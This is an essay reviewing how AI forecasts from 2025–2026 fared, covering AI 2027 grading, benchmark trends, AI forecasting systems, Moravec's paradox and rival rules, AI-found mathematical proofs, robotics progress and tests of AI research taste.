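In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and far surpasses people by the end of 2027. Its authors, who include Scott Alexander, included many numbers so that they could check it later. For each measure, they compare the actual rate of progress with the rate in the scenario.

Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress up to the end of 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. At that rate, progress that takes a year in the scenario would take about eighteen months. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July 2026, and in August the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave a range of 70–90%.

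The rise does not necessarily mean that progress sped up, because the August grading left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025. These included one of the scenario's clearest misses, a predicted score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, when the best model had 74.5%. The result also depends on the method of averaging. The 65% is an average over categories of prediction, while a plain average over individual predictions already gave 75% in February. Events have fairly clearly moved more slowly than in *AI 2027*, but how much more slowly is much less certain.

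On one measure, the grade depends on whether an error in the published forecast is corrected. METR's time horizon was growing at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, which contained the error, but at 1.04 times the pace of the curve that the forecasters' model implied.

The scenario also described the course of events its authors thought most likely, not their median forecast, and they considered delays more probable than an even faster course. Lifland's own median date for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers was 2030. Progress slower than in *AI 2027* could therefore still be as fast as they expected. In early 2026 they moved their dates earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers went from late 2029 to mid-2028.

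The leaders of AI companies were the other group that expected too much. Todd thinks they were only a little too optimistic, and suggests reading "in six months" as six to eighteen months. A well-known forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, fits this reasonably well. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, but did not make clear whose code he meant. By September this had not happened for the world's programmers, but it was much closer to the truth inside Anthropic.

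This is a good record compared with that of the executives who promised driverless cars by 2020. A likely reason is that the head of an AI company has often seen the next model at work before making a prediction about it, whereas no car maker had a working driverless taxi in 2016. But these leaders' boldest claims are that human-level or superhuman AI will arrive between 2026 and 2029, and most of those dates are still ahead. Murphy and colleagues asked their expert panel to predict how its own members would judge progress in 2030. On average, the experts expected only 23% of members to call it "rapid", the scenario closest to what the leaders describe.

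Companies can also overestimate their own revenue while outsiders underestimate the industry's. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report from October 2026 that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion lower than earlier projections. Yet outsiders had underestimated the combined revenue of the two largest companies, largely because Anthropic grew so fast. Even *AI 2027* forecast annual revenue of only $38 billion for the largest company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year.

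### Benchmarks, money, attention and jobs

The Metaculus tournament seemed to show that AI was doing better than people expected on tests and worse than they expected in the real world. Prieto considered this reading but did not fully trust it. Epoch AI quotes a later version by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks that models are becoming more impressive at the rate optimists expect, but more useful at the slower rate sceptics expect.

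The revenue figures count against both versions. Revenue from AI grew faster than almost anyone had predicted, including people who expected machines to surpass humans within five years. AI use at work also exceeded the forecast of most panel members, who expected it to assist with about 4% of work by the end of 2025. The figure was 5.7%, according to Todd.

Investors and the public reacted more slowly than forecast. *AI 2027* predicted that an AI company would be worth $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI reached that value in October. The scenario's largest error was in its forecast of public concern, which the AI Digest respondents also overestimated, by about threefold. Some of them had expected job losses to make AI people's top worry. The measure is demanding, though, because someone can be much more worried about AI than a year ago and still name the cost of living as the country's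 most important problem. The scenario's authors wonder whether they should have chosen a different survey.

Most forecasters expected no large effect on jobs or GDP by late 2026, and Todd sees none. They deserve only modest credit for this, because total employment changes slowly and a forecast of little change from the previous year is nearly always good. The panel may find it harder to forecast the hiring of beginners. At the fifteen largest technology companies, the share of new hires with up to a year's experience fell from 15% in 2023 to about 7% in late 2025. The median expert expects it to stay near 7% until 2040.

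### Two trends and a curve

Todd says his own early forecasts were too low partly because he often chose a number halfway between the old trend in AI progress and the faster one that began in 2024. In early 2025, nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last.

Suppose, for example, that AI can complete tasks that take a person one hour, and that this length had been doubling every seven months but has lately been doubling every four. After two years, it would be about 11 hours on the slower trend and 64 hours on the faster one. A forecaster who averages the number of doublings on the two trends would predict 26 hours. That forecast would be too low by a factor of 2.4 if the faster trend lasts, and too high by the same factor if the slower one returns.

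So a forecaster who picks a middle value is certain to miss, and whether the forecast turns out too high or too low depends on something unknown at the time. This was arguably not a mistake, provided that the range around the forecast included both 11 and 64. The many forecasters who were too low in 2025 and 2026 may all have made the same reasonable bet, and they would have been too high if progress had slowed.

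Todd's second reason is a real error. He had read benchmark scores as if each percentage point were an equal step, so that going from 2% to 4% seemed like a small advance. On a benchmark where AI improves steadily, it can be as large an advance as going from 10% to 20%. Doubling can't continue all the way to 100%, so it is better to work with the odds of solving a problem:

odds = *p* / (1 − *p*)

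where *p* is the score. A score of 50% means odds of 1, and 80% means odds of 4. If the odds double every six months, a benchmark that starts at 2% develops like this:

| Months | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 | 36 | 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2% | 4% | 8% | 14% | 25% | 40% | 57% | 72% |

Extending the first year's gain of about three points every six months in a straight line would give a forecast of a little over 20% at the end.

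FrontierMath followed this pattern closely. The best score rose from 2% in late 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025, which multiplied the odds by 34 in about thirteen months. At that rate, the score would reach about 89% in September 2026, close to the actual 94%. The result that made Todd's 32% look so low can therefore be explained without a sudden leap.

This calculation is easy now that we know which benchmark to choose. Some AI Digest respondents reasoned similarly about SWE-bench Verified, where the best score was already 72% after o3. They expected the score to rise through the steep middle of the curve to nearly 90%, but it reached only 81%. Epoch AI has no good explanation for the shortfall. Probably 5% to 10% of the benchmark's questions are faulty, which is too few to explain the gap.

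Todd writes that he had corrected both errors by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved. He may have overcorrected when forecasting the AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026. His median is $225 billion, which he now thinks could be too high.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems also learned to make short-range forecasts during this period. Each season Metaculus compares a team of the ten best AI systems with a team of ten professional forecasters on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals led by 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that their lead was 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 points in the summer, which is well within chance. The four best individual forecasters that summer were still people.

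The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result in July 2026. ForecastBench, the institute's own test, takes half of its questions from data series such as share prices and half from prediction markets, where people bet on events. A serious weakness of the comparison, which the institute acknowledges, is that it last asked superforecasters for forecasts in 2024 and has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions.

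Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest because it sells forecasts by superforecasters, disputes the result. Its *Not So Fast* objects that many of the market questions are easy to answer from records, such as whether July 2026 will be the warmest July so far. It also suspects that the systems copy the market price. Copying is a fair concern on ForecastBench, and *The copier line* gives it some support. Of 527 forecasters on that test, 442 scored worse than the market price they had been shown, and none was demonstrably better.

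In the Metaculus Cup, people and machines compete on about fifty questions each season. Humans took the first two places in spring 2026, and an AI system came third. In August, de Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a bot was in first place halfway through the summer contest. He works with a company that builds such systems, but a year earlier he had written that they could not compete with the best human forecasters. AFP reported in October that AI systems had finished first and second. Luck can strongly affect rankings based on fifty questions, so the results are better evidence that people and machines are about equal than that either is ahead.

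We can also score forecasts of when these systems would arrive. In 2025 the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to need another 10 to 15 years to match top forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen said one or two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*. If 2026 is the right year, Silver's date error is at least +9 years and Cowen's is between 0 and +1. The institute had drawn a straight line through past scores, which reached the superforecasters' level in November 2026, a few months after the systems arrived. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) gives the uncertainty around that date as December 2025 to January 2028.

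None of these comparisons tests how well AI systems forecast AI capabilities. The Metaculus seasons do include questions about the AI industry. *FutureEval Spring Results* mentions one on whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by mid-March, and another on whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May. But these questions are about what companies and officials will do in the next few months, and a system could answer them well without any idea of what the next model will be able to do. Their scores are also averaged with those for questions about elections and sport.

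Machines have now caught up with superforecasters, but superforecasters were the group that most underestimated AI, so the skill may not carry over to forecasts of AI. A language model may also be handicapped by the age of its training data. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a test in which accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by about a fifth over four years as that data aged. Searching the news reduced the loss but did not eliminate it. A system that learned about AI mainly from texts written in 2025 may start with the same low expectations as the people who wrote them.

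In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) calls for research on how quickly forecasting systems lose accuracy as questions become less like the traditional ones. Part of that research would be easy to do for AI capabilities, because LEAP already asks its members every month what AI will be able to do. The same questions could go to the best forecasting systems on the same day, with search tools but without the panel's answers.

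## 2024–2026: can a rule tell which capability comes next?

Forecasters can extend a trend only for tasks at which AI already has some success. If every system scores zero on a task, they need another reason to expect the capability early or late. Many people use Moravec's paradox, which implies that machines will prove theorems before they can fix a tap.

### Moravec's argument from evolution

Moravec explained the paradox in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, in a passage that *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* quotes. His argument has five steps:

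1. Animals have had up to a billion years of practice at sensing and moving, but people have thought abstractly for perhaps less than 100,000 years.
2. Natural selection has therefore had far longer to improve sensing and moving, and large parts of the human brain serve these abilities.
3. Those parts mostly work without our noticing, and they work well in almost everybody. Moravec wrote that we are so good at perception and movement "that we make the difficult look easy".
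4. Abstract thought is "a new trick" that people have not mastered. It feels hard because we are bad at it.
5. Engineers start from nothing in both cases, so they should find reasoning much easier to build than sight or movement.

The last step is the weakest because it assumes that whatever took a long time to evolve will also take engineers a long time to build. Muscles evolved over hundreds of millions of years, yet early steam engines were far stronger than any horse.

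### Erdil's version

In December 2024 Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, wrote that Moravec's explanation captured something important but was inadequate. Communication, for example, is also an old skill, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do.

Erdil started with how much information evolution could store in our genes. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If recording the strength of each one takes a byte, recording them all takes 100 terabytes. The human genome holds about 400 megabytes by Erdil's count, which is 250,000 times less. Genes therefore can't specify the strength of every synapse in an adult brain. They can specify the brain's general layout, some basic instincts and a way of learning, and the brain has to learn the rest during a person's life.

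Erdil then compared this learning with the training of AI systems. He estimated that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ calculations a second. A 30-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, so learning up to that age takes 10²³ to 10²⁵ calculations. The leading AI systems of 2024 were trained with at least as many calculations, and on far more data than any person ever sees. They still had not surpassed people, so he concluded that the brain must have better algorithms for at least some skills.

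The human brain doesn't have excellent algorithms for every skill. Many language models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and answer complex questions about them, which people can't do. Erdil expects the brain to have such algorithms only for skills that are old and that also made a large difference to survival or reproduction. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Communication is old, but an animal gains little from being eloquent if others can't understand it. The kind of reasoning that separates us from chimpanzees is too recent.

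This version of the argument gives forecasters something to measure, the gap between the median and the best performer at a task. When selection for a skill has been strong for a long time, nearly everyone is good at it and the best are not far ahead. People think such a skill is easy because they judge difficulty by how far ordinary performers fall short of the best. For example, nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as another person's, but one mathematician can easily be ten times as productive as another. Erdil therefore expects machines to take over a task earlier if the gap is wide, provided that the median and the best performer have had the same training.

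Erdil calls the gap between the best and the median human performers one signal among many, and it can mislead. In any given year the best stock-pickers do far better than the median, but much of that is luck, so the gap is a poor reason to expect machines to predict share prices soon. Erdil also gives weight to data, because a machine with worse algorithms can make up for them by learning from many more examples.

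His argument led to this list:

| Work | When Erdil expected automation | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract parts of mathematics and science, including AI research | Early, despite a shortage of good data | AI has proved famous conjectures |
| Software engineering | Early | AI writes large programs |
| Novels, music and digital art | Early | AI produces all three, as it already did in 2024 |
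| High-level management | Early in part, with people keeping the posts | Unclear |
| Car repair, plumbing and surgery | Late | People still do most of the manual work |

Teachers and pharmacists are not in the late group, although they usually work in person, because their jobs need little dexterity.

Erdil gave no dates, so only the order can be scored. Leaving out management, pairing each of his three early groups with each of his three late occupations gives nine pairs, and all nine came in the order he expected. This result is less impressive because the art tools already existed and OpenAI had announced o3, with its big jump on FrontierMath, a week before the essay. Still, AI researchers surveyed that same month put the solution of a major open problem three decades away, so placing mathematics early in the order was not the usual view.

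AI research itself has moved in the direction he expected. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites an internal Anthropic index in which the company's model Claude led 26% of the measured model-development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still set and supervised the tasks.

### Narayanan's objection

In January 2026 Narayanan argued that nobody had ever tested Moravec's paradox and that it has no power to predict. A proper test would take a sample of all tasks, measure how hard each one is for people and for AI, and see how the two are related. He thinks that AI researchers have looked only at the tasks that interest them. His examples fill a table with four cells:

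| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Judging how bright an image is, playing noughts and crosses (*ignored*) | Playing football (*studied*) |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web (*studied*) | Picking hit songs, predicting share prices, reading undeciphered scripts (*ignored*) |

Programmers solve thousands of tasks like those in the top left cell without anyone writing about them, and there is hardly any progress to write about in the bottom right cell. Attention goes to the other two cells, where the difficulty is reversed.

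This effect could be strong. Suppose 1,000 tasks are split evenly among four cells, easy or hard for people and easy or hard for AI, so that difficulty for people has no relation to difficulty for AI. If researchers discuss 90% of the tasks in the two cells where difficulty is reversed and 10% of those in the other two, they will discuss 450 tasks with reversed difficulty and 50 without. The correlation among the discussed tasks would be −0.8, so the paradox would appear to hold even though there is no correlation across all 1,000 tasks.

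This is a strong objection to the popular saying that whatever is hard for people is easy for machines. It is a weaker objection to Erdil's view, since he rejects that saying too. He thinks a task's difficulty for people is related to its difficulty for AI, but that the relation is hard to see because evolution favored some skills over others. Testing his version would require sorting tasks by how long ago the underlying skills evolved. Even then, he would have to explain why a program can judge brightness, a very old skill, in one line of code.

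Computer vision is Narayanan's best example of how the paradox can mislead. People cited it as an illustration of the paradox until around 2012, when programs suddenly became much better at recognising objects. Most of the ideas behind the advance dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's book, but researchers had not yet tried them on fast graphics chips. Narayanan warns that robotics could change just as quickly, so its slow progress is no reason to feel safe. He is right that nobody could have used the paradox to predict the date. The order it implies did hold, however, since computers could do arithmetic and play chess long before they became good at vision.

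Narayanan also denied that reasoning is easy for AI. The programs Moravec had in mind, such as STRIPS from the 1970s, solved problems such as how to stack blocks, but failed in ordinary situations that call for common sense. Narayanan wrote in January 2026 that AI that could replace human experts in open-ended fields such as law or scientific research was "still very much unsolved".

He suggested non-biological explanations. A program can learn from millions of games of chess because it gets each result at once, but there is no immediate way to tell which of millions of legal arguments are good. In medicine, reasoning can't make up for discoveries that haven't been made. He added that he could be wrong about reasoning and that a breakthrough might come the next day.

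### The mathematics of 2026

In May 2026, an OpenAI model settled a fairly well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed exactly six months later.

The first Millennium Prize problem that AI solved concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which apply Newton's second law to fluids. The question is whether a three-dimensional fluid flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that the speed can grow without limit. In the solution, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and creates a vortex that spirals inwards, getting longer, thinner and faster, while its total energy stays finite.

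About 10,000 agents, copies of a model that can run programs and message one another, found the proof in 88 hours. Another model took 17 more hours to translate it into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. OpenAI's staff assigned some groups of agents to prove that fluids stay smooth and others to disprove it. They also moved agents from other problems to this one and passed useful ideas between groups.

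The agents also relied on earlier human work. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already found a way to stack infinitely many smooth solutions so that together they blow up. Their method needed a rough force, and the remaining problem was to make it work with a smooth one.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took as much computing as three hours of the most expensive version of ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate that each result cost $100 to $1,000.

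OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. It had tried about 4,000 problems, so the model fully solved around 6% of them. Four days after the release, 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs.

Another batch followed on 26 October. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, reports that it included a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle in which *n* yes-or-no choices must satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the choices. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps, and most computer scientists believed that no method could reduce the exponent below some fixed fraction of *n*. The model found a method whose exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction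 of *n* as the puzzles grow. 张 (2026), in *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现*, dates the discovery to 16 October and the Lean proof to the following day.

3-SAT is an NP-complete problem, and Narayanan had used NP-complete problems as examples of tasks likely to stay hard for AI forever. They may still be hard, because the new method is not necessarily fast in practice. But the mathematical reasons to expect them to be so hard are weaker than they were in January.

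### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. It concerns the function

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

extended to complex numbers for which the sum itself has no finite value. Apart from some well-understood zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, every *s* at which the function equals zero has a real part between 0 and 1. The hypothesis is that the real part is always exactly ½.

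AI reached the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in stages. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described an attempt by Claude that failed but raised the proven minimum share of zeros with real part ½ from 41.6% to 67.2%. One of OpenAI's October papers proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof that he had made with Claude.

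The difference between the last two results is enormous. There are about 279 trillion primes below 10¹⁶. A standard formula estimates this number, and the zeros limit how far off the estimate can be. With the October result, the limit at this size is roughly (10¹⁶)^(7/8), or 100 trillion, which is hardly any use. Under the Riemann hypothesis, the error is less than

√*x* · ln *x* / 8π

for *x* above about 2,700. For *x* = 10¹⁶, this is about 150 million, or one part in two million of the total.

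Alpöge's proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, after volunteers had made four checks. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was already part of Lean's standard mathematical library. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly the statement in the library. Several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted every step, and two of these checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof.

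*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) notes that versions in ordinary mathematical language ran to more than 250,000 pages, so no person could have checked the proof by reading it. An expert also had to guide Claude for months to produce it, which was not true of most of the October results.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI reasoning works only in closed domains such as chess. The rules of logic are fixed, but nobody had listed the ideas that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need. But a computer could check every line, and Narayanan had suggested that such checks matter. His explanation of where AI would struggle looks fairly good after 2026, though his doubts about AI reasoning in general look much less justified.

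The evidence for Moravec's claim that abstract thought isn't intrinsically difficult is also mixed. Many of the October proofs were cheap, but agents wrote about 130 billion tokens (words or parts of words) to produce the Navier–Stokes proof, which one OpenAI researcher estimated cost several million dollars. Some problems may have been easier than their reputation suggested. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician quoted by Scientific American, suspects that experts and students spend less time on a problem once people call it hard, so an easy solution can go unnoticed for years.

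### What robots can do

Robots do best where the work always looks the same. In November 2025 the robot maker Figure reported that its humanoid robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory in about 1,250 hours of running, or around 72 an hour. The parts came in racks and went into a fixed frame for welding, the kind of simplified environment Simon described in 1960.

Homes are much harder for robots. In 2025 Physical Intelligence, a company that trains robots, tested one in kitchens and bedrooms it had never encountered. After training in about 100 homes, the robot tidied a new home roughly as well as one that had also trained in that home, but it was slow and made mistakes. When the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household robot that October, it planned to have remote staff guide the machine through chores it had not yet learned.

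Benaich describes one of the more recent trials, in which S1, a model from the company Skild, watched a video of an unfamiliar task and then tried to do it without further training. S1 scored 66% on Skild's own measure of success at the steps of a task, compared with 9% for a model that had the same training data but received its instructions in words. Benaich, who invests in robotics companies, thinks robotics is nearing the stage that language models reached with GPT-2 in 2019, when they were promising but unreliable.

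A robot can complete single steps more reliably than whole tasks. If it manages each step 95% of the time and a chore has ten steps, it finishes the chore without an error in about 60% of its attempts (0.95¹⁰). To complete the chore 95% of the time, it needs to succeed at about 99.5% of the steps, unless it can notice and correct its mistakes.

### Brooks on touch

In a September 2025 essay, Brooks explained why he expected slow progress. Several companies hoped to make humanoid robots good with their hands by training them on videos of people at work. Brooks thinks this will fail because video doesn't record what the hands feel. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including roughly 1,000 in each fingertip. He cites an experiment by the neuroscientist Roland Johansson in which a person takes a match from a box and lights it within seconds. When their fingertips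 are numbed, the same person fumbles and takes about four times as long, even though they can still see the match.

Brooks also argues against expecting more data to solve the problem. Programs that learned to recognise speech and pictures benefited from decades of work on recording sound and images and preparing them for computers. Nobody has done comparable work for touch. His point goes further than Polanyi's. People can't say how they recognise a cat, but a photograph contains everything a program needs to learn to do it. If Brooks is right, a video of someone lighting a match lacks the information about touch that a robot needs to learn the task.

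Researchers who train robots have mostly replied with demonstrations. In 2023 Tony Zhao and colleagues at Stanford had people steer a pair of cheap robot arms by hand, without touch feedback. From about ten minutes of such examples, the arms learned to put a battery into a remote control and open a small plastic cup, and they succeeded in 80% to 90% of attempts. In December 2025 Physical Intelligence tried a list of household tasks that the roboticist Benjie Holson had proposed as a test, such as washing a greasy pan, using a key and making a peanut butter sandwich. Its robots relied on cameras and succeeded in about half of their attempts on average.

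Robots can learn some delicate work without touch, which counts against the strongest reading of Brooks's essay, that such work requires it. In his own example, the person with numb fingers did eventually light the match. Touch may matter mainly for speed and reliability, but a household robot has to be reliable to be useful.

In May 2025 Amazon introduced Vulcan, a warehouse robot with force sensors that give it a sense of touch. It can pick and store about three quarters of the kinds of items Amazon stocks, at about the speed of the company's staff. Engineers can evidently build useful touch sensors for a limited job, but this is still some way from a hand that can light a match, find a coin in a pocket and button a shirt.

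### Automatic checks and plentiful data

A rival rule, not based on evolution, is that AI will first master tasks that have many examples to learn from and answers that a computer can check for correctness.

A check helps because it makes rare successes useful. Suppose a model solves a certain problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

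1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If *p* is one in a thousand, 1,000 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success and 3,000 give 95%. A computer with a proof checker can find any correct answers among the 3,000, which somebody would otherwise have to read. Developers can also train the model on its successes, making the steps that led to them more likely. The model then succeeds more often, which produces more examples.

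Most of a plumber's work offers nothing similar. Each attempt takes minutes or hours, a failure may flood the kitchen, and a bad joint may not leak for a year. There is also much less data. The roboticist Ken Goldberg estimated in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. Skild trained S1 on 100,000 hours of experience, which is a little over 11 years.

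The rule explains why AI has been better at producing proofs than at explaining them clearly, which Erdil's rule does not. Both skills are recent in evolutionary terms and vary greatly between people, but a computer can check only the proof. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranks three AI-assisted results announced on 20 November by how well people had digested them. One, about fluids without friction, had a readable paper. A stronger version of the Navier–Stokes result had a paper with a broadly clear strategy, but it still needed proper writing. The Riemann proof existed only as code. Tristan Buckmaster, who worked on the two results about fluids, called an earlier proof that AI had written for him the most horrendous he had ever read.

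This evidence is only suggestive, since a team in a hurry may put off the explanation whether or not it is hard. It is also unclear how much Lean helped the models find their proofs. OpenAI's agents wrote their Navier–Stokes proof in ordinary mathematical language before it was translated into Lean. The Lean check led other people to trust the result within days, but the formula describes a different benefit.

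### Where the rules disagree

Machines proved famous theorems before they could do a plumber's job, and they wrote software before they could perform surgery. Both examples fit the rule about checks and data as well as they fit Moravec's paradox, which many people take them to prove. To choose between the two rules, we need tasks for which their predictions differ.

| What happened | Erdil: recent skills first | Checks and data first |
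|---|---|---|
| AI proved famous theorems before it could do a plumber's job | Fits | Fits |
| AI recognised cats in the 2010s but wrote good history essays only from about 2023 | Does not fit by age of skill | Fits |
| A robot outran the fastest people in April 2026, before AI solved a Millennium Prize problem | Does not fit | Neutral |
| AI wrote good essays and drew illustrations before it could tile a roof | Fits | Fits for data but not for checks |
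| AI beat the best Go players in 2016 but not the best Angry Birds players by 2023 | Neutral | Does not fit |

Recognising animals is a far older skill than writing essays, but machines had millions of labelled pictures to train on. Erdil could fairly answer that his rule also counts data, but then it partly overlaps with its rival. Running is another old skill, and engineers often train robots to walk and run in simulations, where a computer can measure their speed and register every fall. Robots also have powerful motors and don't get tired, and the first steam engines had similar advantages.

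Checks and data don't explain everything either. AI learned to produce history essays and illustrations from a huge supply of examples, although no computer can reliably tell whether an essay is good or an illustration is beautiful. Programs have also mastered Go with only an automatic check, by playing against themselves without any human games. But having one of the two isn't always enough. Angry Birds keeps score automatically, yet AI did not master it early, perhaps because too few well-funded researchers tried. Companies also had millions of miles of driving data long before cars could drive without a person at the wheel.

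Narayanan would point out that the choice of comparisons matters. All five rows cover tasks that people in AI already found interesting, and they were chosen after the results were known. Five comparisons chosen this way are too few to justify much trust in either rule.

Running a large company and plugging in a cable could provide a better test of the two rules in the next few years. Running a large company is a recent skill in evolutionary terms, and the best managers are far ahead of the median, so Erdil's rule suggests that AI will become good at such decisions fairly early, even if people keep the jobs. The rule about checks suggests that this will happen late, because it may take years to find out whether a decision was good, and nobody can rerun the company to see what another choice would have done. The predictions are reversed for plugging in a cable. It takes hand control that evolution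 has had a very long time to improve, but a robot can try thousands of times, and a computer can detect at once whether the cable is connected. If robots can connect any cable in any office before AI makes better decisions than a good chief executive, that will be evidence for the rule about checks and against Erdil's.

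## Late 2026: what is now said to remain hard for AI

People who doubt that AI will soon take over most skilled work no longer cite mathematics as hard for AI. They now make four main claims, besides pointing to the clumsiness of robots. They say AI can't judge which research is worth doing and does badly where no computer can check the answer. They also say it can't see long, messy projects through or learn on the job, and that it lacks much of what people know at work because nobody has written it down.

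### Choosing what to research

Some of the people who make the first claim build AI. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have a full AI researcher by March 2028. But according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people still set the company's research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

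There are good reasons to expect AI to acquire this kind of judgment late. A researcher may wait years to learn whether a direction was worth pursuing, and never learns what the rejected directions would have produced. Published papers mostly describe projects that worked, so a model trained on them gets few examples of bad ideas that researchers sensibly dropped.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, divide research taste into picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results, and they tested the last two. They set eight tasks in AI research, such as choosing the data to train a language model on. The model under test only describes experiments. A second AI system, the same one in every run, programs them, runs them and reports back. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100, a chip for training AI. The researchers also recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and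 used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. They then calculated

compute multiplier = (chip hours the expert needs to reach a score) / (chip hours the model needs to reach it)

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, so it would need about 17 hours to get a result that took the expert 40 hours. The uncertainty is large, but the whole range (1.15 to 4.37) is above 1. An attempt cost $282 on average for the model and $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, though the quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months.

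Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas by having an AI system label 540 of the models' final submissions. None contained a component missing from the existing literature. The experts' submissions contained no inventions either, as 20% tuned a standard recipe, 72% combined known methods and 8% modified a known method. The experts had one clear advantage. The strongest of them began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs and then ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run.

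AI can already choose experiments well, at least on small problems with a clear goal. It is worse at choosing which problem to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better proposal in 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher, and most models did little better than guessing. However, the researchers had agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussing the proposals, and the 92 pairs are those on which they felt strongly afterwards. Since experts agreed so little at first, some of what they call judgment may be personal preference.

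Two more tests from autumn 2026 support the same conclusion. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) had six models propose and rank 415 small experiments that built on recent papers. The models' top-ranked experiments were better than random picks, but not clearly better than the first ones they had written down. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals, based on literature up to 2025, with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches. That comparison is a little harsh, because a good idea counts as a miss if nobody pursued it that year.

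AI's poor judgment about problems has not obviously slowed the companies down, since their staff can supply that judgment. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR, which had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025 and saw no bottleneck that would stop them from speeding up further. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

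### Work that no computer can check

The second claim, from Narayanan, is that AI might stay weak at law because computers can't mark its attempts there. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, all focused on programming and mathematics, and warned that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up in the same way.

In November 2026 METR published new tests of the skills that AI research requires, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report in *MIT Technology Review*. The first result is hard to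 interpret without knowing how many tests designed by, say, a good doctoral student the same staff would have found useful.

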